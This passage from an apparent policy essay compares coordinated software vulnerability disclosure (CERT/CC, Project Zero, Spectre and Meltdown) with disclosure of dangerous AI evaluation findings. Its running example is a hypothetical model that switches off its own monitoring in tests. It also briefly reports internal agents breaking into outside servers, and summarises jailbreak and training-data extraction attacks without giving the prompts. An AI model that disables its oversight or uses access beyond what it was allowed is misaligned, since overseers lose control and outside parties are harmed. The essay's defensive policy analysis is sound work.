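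A dangerous model that has not yet hurt anyone is a harder case because evaluators sometimes misread tests, and a false alarm could make a lab lose a launch. It seems better to permit outside disclosure, as the accountants' code does, than to require it, and to limit it to the government at first. Contracts could grant this permission now, but a law would be safer because a lab could otherwise choose the evaluator that asked for the fewest rights. Legislators could also protect evaluators from lawsuits, which Brundage and colleagues would make conditional on following established good practice.

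With that permission, the evaluator could tell officials that a model due out in two weeks has repeatedly switched off its monitoring in tests, and that Lab A disputes how much this matters. Officials could then question the lab themselves. The evaluator would not need to give them the training method or the request that triggers the behaviour, and Lab B would learn nothing unless the officials told it.

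## Lessons from software vulnerability disclosure

Security researchers spent decades arguing about a similar problem. If a researcher finds a flaw in a company's product and publishes it at once, criminals can use it before anyone has a fix. If she tells only the company, it may do nothing, and its customers stay exposed without knowing it. Most of the profession has settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company first and publishes later, usually by a deadline. Unlike the evaluator at Lab A, she doesn't need the company's permission to publish.

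### The steps and the deadlines

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has helped researchers and software makers (vendors) deal with one another since 1988. A typical case at CERT/CC goes like this:

1. A researcher reports a flaw, ideally after trying to contact the vendor directly.
2. CERT/CC decides whether to take the case. If it does, it passes the report to the vendor.
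3. It plans to publish after an embargo, a period of agreed secrecy. This usually ends 45 days after its first attempt to reach the vendor, but the parties can negotiate another date.
4. If the vendor replies, CERT/CC helps it develop and test a fix, and helps warn other companies whose products depend on the faulty code.
5. CERT/CC publishes a description of the flaw.

The 45-day rule dates from October 2000, when CERT/CC (2000) announced it on a security mailing list. The centre publishes on schedule even if the vendor has no fix. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* allows it to publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix requires a change to a technical standard. A vendor that disagrees with the finding can have its own statement published too. AI evaluators could offer labs the same right of reply instead of a veto.

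Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. If the vendor releases a fix in that time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019).

| | CERT/CC | Project Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline | 45 days | 90 days |
| The vendor fixes the flaw in time | The parties can agree on a date | Details come out 30 days after the fix |
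| The fix is nearly ready at the deadline | CERT/CC may negotiate | Up to 14 more days |
| Attackers are already using the flaw | Probably sooner | 7 days |
| Who gets the details early | The vendor, and trusted parties who can help or are at risk | Normally only the vendor |

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces each report within about a week. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis (2025) announced the trial for the team and explained that a fix often passes through several companies. A chip maker may repair its driver, for example, but phone owners stay exposed until the phone's manufacturer adopts the repair and sends it to them. A manufacturer that sees the early announcement knows to ask the chip maker what is coming.

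The trial was still running in November 2026. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed several flaws that the team had reported to Apple on October 30, with deadlines of January 28, 2027. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, the security writer Schneier (2025) liked the extra pressure the change put on vendors but worried that announcing a flaw without indicating how serious it is could cause needless panic.

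### Why a deadline changes the bargaining

For more than a decade before Project Zero, its researchers let vendors decide when to publish details of a flaw. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. A vendor with that control loses little by waiting, because its customers don't know they are at risk. Under a deadline, delay risks making the flaw public before it is fixed, and the vendor can't avoid the deadline by arguing that the flaw is minor. If a vendor tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details immediately.

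The threat is also more credible because the deadline is a standing rule. A researcher who set a new deadline for each case would have to defend it every time, and a vendor with good lawyers might persuade her to extend it. By July 2025, Project Zero had made exceptions in only 10 of about 2,100 cases. It also applies its rules to Google's own products.

Vendors mostly meet Project Zero's deadlines. After the team introduced a 14-day grace period in February 2015, vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 within the extra two weeks. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a fix. One vendor's response times improved by 40% over seven years.

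These figures come from Project Zero and have no control group, so better tools or growing concern about security may explain some of the improvement. Project Zero also acknowledges that some vendors have prioritized its reports over others that had no deadline. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from handling less famous researchers' reports more slowly. Even so, vendors would very likely have been slower if they could have postponed publication indefinitely.

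Project Zero resembles an AI evaluator in having a conflict of interest, because it works for Google, which competes with many of the vendors whose flaws the team finds. Schneier points out that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. An information barrier addresses part of this conflict. Normally only Project Zero's members and a few engineers working inside the team can read its reports before publication, so other Google teams that use the faulty software don't get a head start. No barrier can stop Google from benefiting once a report is public, but the fixed deadline leaves the team less room to treat rivals more harshly.

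### Legal safe harbours

A researcher who is free to publish may still be afraid to, because testing someone else's system can break computer crime laws or a website's terms of use. A legal safe harbour protects people who follow certain rules, such as testing in good faith and reporting what they find.

Legal protection for people who report flaws can be narrow. According to HackerOne's *Global Vulnerability Policy Map*, a French law of 2016 covers people who report a flaw in good faith to the national cybersecurity agency and to nobody else. It would not protect someone who published the flaw. Since 2022 the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law, but a company can still sue them.

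AI researchers have asked for similar protection. At a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, argued that the law needs to protect research into problems such as bias and harmful outputs as well as security flaws. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also supported safe harbours for outside evaluators.

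These safe-harbour proposals would mainly help researchers who test public models without an invitation. An evaluator like METR already has the lab's permission to test, so it faces little legal risk under hacking laws. It is constrained mainly by the confidentiality agreement it signed to get access, so a safe harbour would be of much use to it only if it also overrode that agreement for certain disclosures.

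### Spectre and Meltdown

Disclosure deadlines work best when one vendor can fix the flaw on its own. Spectre and Meltdown, two processor design flaws, affected several competitors at once. Meltdown mainly affected Intel's processors, while Spectre affected those of Intel, AMD and Arm. Modern processors save time by guessing which instructions they will need next and running them early. If a guess is wrong, the processor discards the results, but they leave traces in its fast temporary memory. Researchers found that a malicious program could use those traces to work out passwords or other data it had no right to read, including another customer's data on a shared cloud server.

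| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| June 1, 2017 | Jann Horn of Project Zero reports the problem to Intel, AMD and Arm |
| Second half of 2017 | Microsoft, Amazon, Apple and other large companies join the secret effort to prepare fixes; academic researchers find the flaws independently |
| August 30, 2017 | The 90-day deadline passes; Google has agreed to extend it |
| December 26, 2017 | An AMD engineer explains on a public Linux mailing list why AMD's chips don't need a new protection |
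| January 2, 2018 | The Register, a technology news site, reports a serious flaw in Intel's chips |
| January 3, 2018 | Google and the other researchers publish |
| January 9, 2018 | The planned publication date |

The secret lasted 216 days, far longer than Project Zero's usual limit. Linux developers had to write their fix in public, since anyone can read Linux's code. Outsiders noticed that the developers were rushing through a large change that would slow computers down, and the AMD engineer's message gave them a strong hint why. Everyone involved then had to publish six days early, before some of the fixes were ready.

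In late January the Wall Street Journal reported that Intel had told a small group of customers about the flaws in advance, including the Chinese companies Lenovo and Alibaba, but had not told the US government. Officials at the Department of Homeland Security learned of them from the news. The report raised the possibility that the Chinese government had found out first, but gave no evidence, and Alibaba called the idea baseless. Intel told members of Congress that it had not informed US cybersecurity officials because there was no sign anyone had exploited the flaws.

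Some of Intel's choices about whom to tell early are easy to defend. Lenovo makes a large share of the world's computers, and its customers would have been at risk if it had not prepared. But the embargo also gave the largest cloud companies months to protect their servers, while smaller competitors such as Joyent and DigitalOcean learned of the flaws when the public did. CERT/CC had no advance notice either, and its first public advice was to replace the processor, which was technically sound but impractical for nearly everyone.

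Project Zero normally refuses to share its reports with third parties under embargo, because it has seen this lead to leaks, slower fixes and inconsistent decisions about whom to include. The disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown had all three problems to some degree. However, telling only the chip makers would not have worked, because operating systems had to change as well.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an international association, has published guidelines for cases that involve several parties. The 2020 version advises companies to build relationships before an emergency, communicate clearly, use a neutral coordinator where that would help, and prepare to respond quickly if the flaw leaks early. A coordinator would have been useful in 2017, because Intel had to decide which of its customers' competitors to warn. An AI evaluator that finds the same flaw at two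 labs would be in a similar position, but with the added difficulty that both labs are its clients.

### When governments keep flaws secret

Intel may also have had a reason not to tell the government early. Intelligence agencies use undisclosed flaws to spy on other countries, so a government that learns of one has to choose between using it and getting it fixed.

In the United States, officials from several agencies use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose rules the government published in 2017, to decide whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. They weigh how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how valuable it is for intelligence or police work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects government systems, runs the secretariat. Each year, the officials must reconsider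 every flaw they have kept secret. In 2023 the government disclosed 39 flaws, including ten that it had considered in earlier years, but it does not publish how many it kept secret.

The NSA's experience with a flaw in Microsoft Windows shows how keeping a flaw secret can go wrong. The agency used the flaw for years, until a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained its tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017, and the group published the tool in April. In May, criminals used the tool to spread the WannaCry program, which locked computers around the world and forced English hospitals to cancel thousands of appointments.

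An agreement with a private company can restrict what the government does with a software flaw, even if officials would otherwise disclose it. If Lab A gave CAISI a dangerous finding under such an agreement, the government might not be able to warn anyone else without the lab's consent. A lab could also use its agreement to stop CAISI from passing the finding to an intelligence agency. CAISI's unpublished agreements with the labs may contain either restriction.

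Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours. That November, Alibaba's cloud business told the maintainers of Log4j, a widely used piece of free software, about a severe flaw in it. In December, the ministry responsible suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the business had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry as well.

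The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also requires early reports to public authorities, but only in more serious cases. Since September 11, 2026, manufacturers that learn attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product have had to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. They must send a final report within 14 days after a fix becomes available. The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency. By December 2027, manufacturers must also have a policy on coordinated disclosure.

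While the EU was negotiating the law, dozens of security experts warned that a collection of unfixed flaws would attract hackers and tempt governments to use it for spying. The danger is real, but attackers already know about every flaw that the 24-hour rule covers, which reduces the risk of telling a few more people.

The Act would do little in the Lab A case, because it covers products on the EU market and Lab A hasn't released its model. Nobody has exploited the flaw, either. The Act might cover a chatbot app that people install on their phones, but probably not a model that businesses reach only through an API. The incident reporting rules in the EU's AI Act fit Lab A's model better.

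### What carries over to AI

Some flaws in AI models, like some software bugs, can affect several companies' products. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used openly available models to generate strings of odd-looking text that made the models answer harmful requests. The strings also worked on commercial models they had not been designed for, succeeding in most attempts against GPT-3.5 but only about 2% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude 2. The researchers told the companies before publishing.

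That same year another team, led by Milad Nasr and Nicholas Carlini, asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model eventually stopped and sometimes printed text it had memorised in training, including people's contact details. The team told OpenAI about the flaw on August 30 and published on November 28, 90 days later. A disclosure deadline like those used for software can therefore work for a flaw in a public AI model.

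But it was harder to say when OpenAI had fixed the flaw. A filter can stop people from asking a model to repeat a word forever, but the memorised text stays in the model, and another prompt may bring it out. A security engineer can often correct the faulty line of code, whereas a lab may have to retrain and retest the model without being sure that the problem has gone. If a model is dangerous because it is very good at biology, there may be no fault to correct, and the lab can only restrict who uses the model and for what.

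Many AI flaws are also riskier than software bugs to publish before a fix exists. Project Zero argues that its reports on unfixed bugs barely help attackers, because each report usually describes only one part of an attack, and building the rest takes skill and money. A jailbreak, a prompt that gets past a model's refusals, is often the whole attack, and anyone can copy it. An evaluator that publishes on a deadline should therefore describe the weakness but withhold the exact prompt for longer than a security researcher would.

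Disclosure is easier for AI in one way, because a lab that changes a model on its own servers updates it for every user at once. The extra 30 days that Project Zero allows for installing fixes would therefore rarely be necessary. Models that people have downloaded are the exception, since the lab can't make anyone replace an old copy.

A deadline makes sense even for an unreleased model, which has no customers to protect, if the lab already uses it internally in ways that could harm outsiders. OpenAI's internal agents got into Hugging Face's servers and the Australian Medicare portal, and neither intrusion depended on a release.

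The biggest difference is that evaluators usually see an unreleased model only because the lab invited them. Anyone can buy a phone and look for flaws in it, so Apple can't stop Project Zero by withholding access. If METR published on a date the lab had not accepted, it could be sued and would probably lose access to the lab's next model. It would need to get a publication deadline into the contract before starting work, when the lab has more reason to agree because neither side knows what the evaluator will find.

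### Reporting AI flaws

Software researchers also have established places to send their reports, which AI researchers have lacked. At the Stanford workshop, Carlini said his process for AI flaws amounted to writing a paper and putting it online. He added that a flaw in a model affects companies that build products on it, and nobody had settled who should tell them.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) proposes adopting most of the software disclosure system for AI. Researchers would submit a standard report that identifies the model version and explains how to reproduce the flaw. These instructions matter because a model may behave badly in one attempt out of 50, and a lab that tried the prompt twice could honestly conclude that nothing was wrong. Labs would run disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect good-faith researchers from legal action.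 A coordination centre would pass each report to all the developers and other organisations it concerns.

Such a centre would be most useful for flaws that rivals share, because it could warn several labs at the same time and the evaluator would not have to choose which client to tell first. The centre would need AI expertise, and it would need very good security because it would hold working attacks on many of the world's best models. It would also need clear rules about which labs to include, since warning only the largest American companies would repeat a mistake made in the disclosure of Spectre and Meltdown.

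The labs have started to share some information themselves. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to exchange information on vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025), OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's public models that summer and published the results.

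Such an agreement lets a lab warn its rivals without going through an evaluator. It could work well for jailbreaks, because a lab that reports one today may benefit from a rival's report next month. A lab has much less reason to report that its training method produces a model that disables its monitoring, since the report might delay the model's launch and reveal to rivals how the lab trains its models. The Forum's agreement also doesn't help labs outside the Forum, and it gives evaluators no right to share what they find.

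### Lab A on a 90-day clock

Suppose the evaluator's contract with Lab A contained Project Zero's rules, and the evaluator reported the flaw on the day it learned the launch was six weeks away.

| Day | What the rules would require | What is happening at the labs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluator sends Lab A a full report | Lab A's engineers start looking for a fix |
| 7 | The evaluator announces that it has reported a flaw in Lab A's model | The model is still secret |
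| About 30 | Nothing | The evaluator starts work at Lab B |
| 42 | Nothing | Lab A launches the model |
| 90 | The evaluator publishes if Lab A has not fixed the flaw | Customers have used the model for 48 days |
| 104 | Any 14-day extension ends | Customers have used the model for 62 days |

The disclosure deadline would come too late for this launch. Lab A could release the model without a fix, and its customers would learn of the problem almost seven weeks later. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline would help much more, but it would still fall three days after the launch.

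The contract could instead set the deadline at 90 days or the day of the launch, whichever came first. Lab A could then fix the flaw in six weeks, postpone the launch, or release the model while the evaluator told customers about the risk. Lab A would have little reason to call the deadline arbitrary, since it would have chosen the launch date. If it postponed the launch indefinitely, the 90-day limit would still apply, because Lab A's own agents might be running on the model.

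The announcement on day 7 would also reveal that Lab A had a new model, a problem Project Zero doesn't have because the products it names are already on sale. The evaluator could instead file the notice with a regulator or a neutral body and make it public when the model launches. Outsiders would then learn how long Lab A had known about the flaw, which would give Lab A a reason to act quickly even while the notice was secret.

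On the deadline, the evaluator should publish that the model sometimes switches off its monitoring during long tasks, how often this happens, and what customers can do about it, such as running the monitoring on a separate machine. The evaluator could keep the style of request that triggers the behaviour secret until Lab A has a working fix, and could keep the training method secret permanently, since customers don't need it to protect themselves.

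Disclosure practice is harder to apply to Lab B. Project Zero's practice would be to tell Lab B nothing until publication, which might leave the same flaw in its model for two more months. CERT/CC may share a report early with other vendors that can help, and often includes vendors whose products turn out to be unaffected. CERT/CC's approach seems better here, provided a coordinator asks every lab to check for the behaviour and doesn't name Lab A. Lab B might still guess where the request came from, but it could fix its own model before launch.

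### The 2026 cryptography findings

Cryptography protects online banking, private messages and software updates by relying on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. In 2026, AI models became good enough to find new ways of attacking those problems, and the attacks the labs discovered were even harder to disclose than Lab A's flaw.

At first the labs published such results. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used form of encryption. Neither attack affected any system in use, so there was little reason to keep them secret.

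Other discoveries did affect systems in use. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two labs, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The labs had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. The weaknesses do not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer forms of encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers.

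*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google informed the NSA and CAISI. The labs had not broken the encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. This stayed secret for months, until the public heard on December 2. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) describes a joint warning from the NSA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency and a White House office. They said there was no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA separately told the operators of the most sensitive government systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

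Up to that point, this looks much like coordinated disclosure. The finders warned the authorities first, kept the dangerous details private and gave people a way to protect themselves. A short deadline would have been reckless, because replacing the encryption in the world's computers takes years. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own switch to new encryption by several years and still don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. CERT/CC's policy allows for this by extending the deadline when a fix requires changes to standards.

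The main dispute is about what the government did next. According to a Reuters report carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered research on cryptography at the NSA's request. Anthropic had been waiting since October, and Google's work had nearly stopped in November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require people in the AI industry to have US security clearances for sensitive work of this kind and give the agency the first look at any significant finding.

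OpenAI's Sam Altman called code-breaking a "huge national security issue" and said the government was right to decide who sees what and when. There is a good case for some control. VandeHei reports that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work, and a stolen attack would be useful long before most organisations had changed their encryption.

The cryptographer Goldwasser accepts careful disclosure but opposes slowing down the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). She argues that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it, and that mathematical discoveries won't stay inside one country or a few labs. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest, but two of the labs separately found weaknesses within months of each other, which supports her argument.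 One of Reuters' sources also noted estimates that Chinese models are only about 90 days behind American ones. A long pause could therefore leave American defenders knowing less than their opponents.

The proposed first look also raises a conflict of interest. In ordinary disclosure, the first person told about a flaw can fix it. The NSA protects government systems, but it also has reason to want other people's encryption to stay weak. VandeHei adds that the agency examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them. He compares this to a secret regulatory regime and, unlike the critics, thinks the government's approach looks smart.

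Clearance requirements could also keep evaluators out. Reuters could not establish how widely the NSA planned to apply its rules. If they covered outside testers, an evaluator without cleared staff could not check whether a new model was good at breaking codes. The UK institute might need special permission for tests it can now run by agreement with a lab. According to one of Reuters' sources, some foreign cryptographers might lose the right to read their own work.

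In the blog post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the security expert Christopher Soghoian (2026) objects both to the restrictions and to how little the government has told the public. He criticises officials for not naming the affected encryption. He wants independent cryptographers to be briefed and free to speak, and he wants NIST, which sets the civilian standards, to speak for the government instead of the NSA. He also writes that the scales of the Vulnerabilities Equities Process are "tilted". The lack of detail did harm. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the announcement, although nobody had shown a working attack.

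Officials could name the affected algorithms and keep the methods of attack secret, much as Project Zero names a product before it explains the flaw. But the name of an algorithm is probably more useful to an attacker than knowing that a phone has a bug, because it shows a well-funded government where to spend its computing power. Officials may therefore have good reason to wait while the most important systems switch algorithms. They could still announce a date by which they will name the affected algorithms, or explain publicly why they need longer. Banks and software companies would then have a deadline to work towards, and the NSA would have to defend any decision to keep the secret indefinitely.
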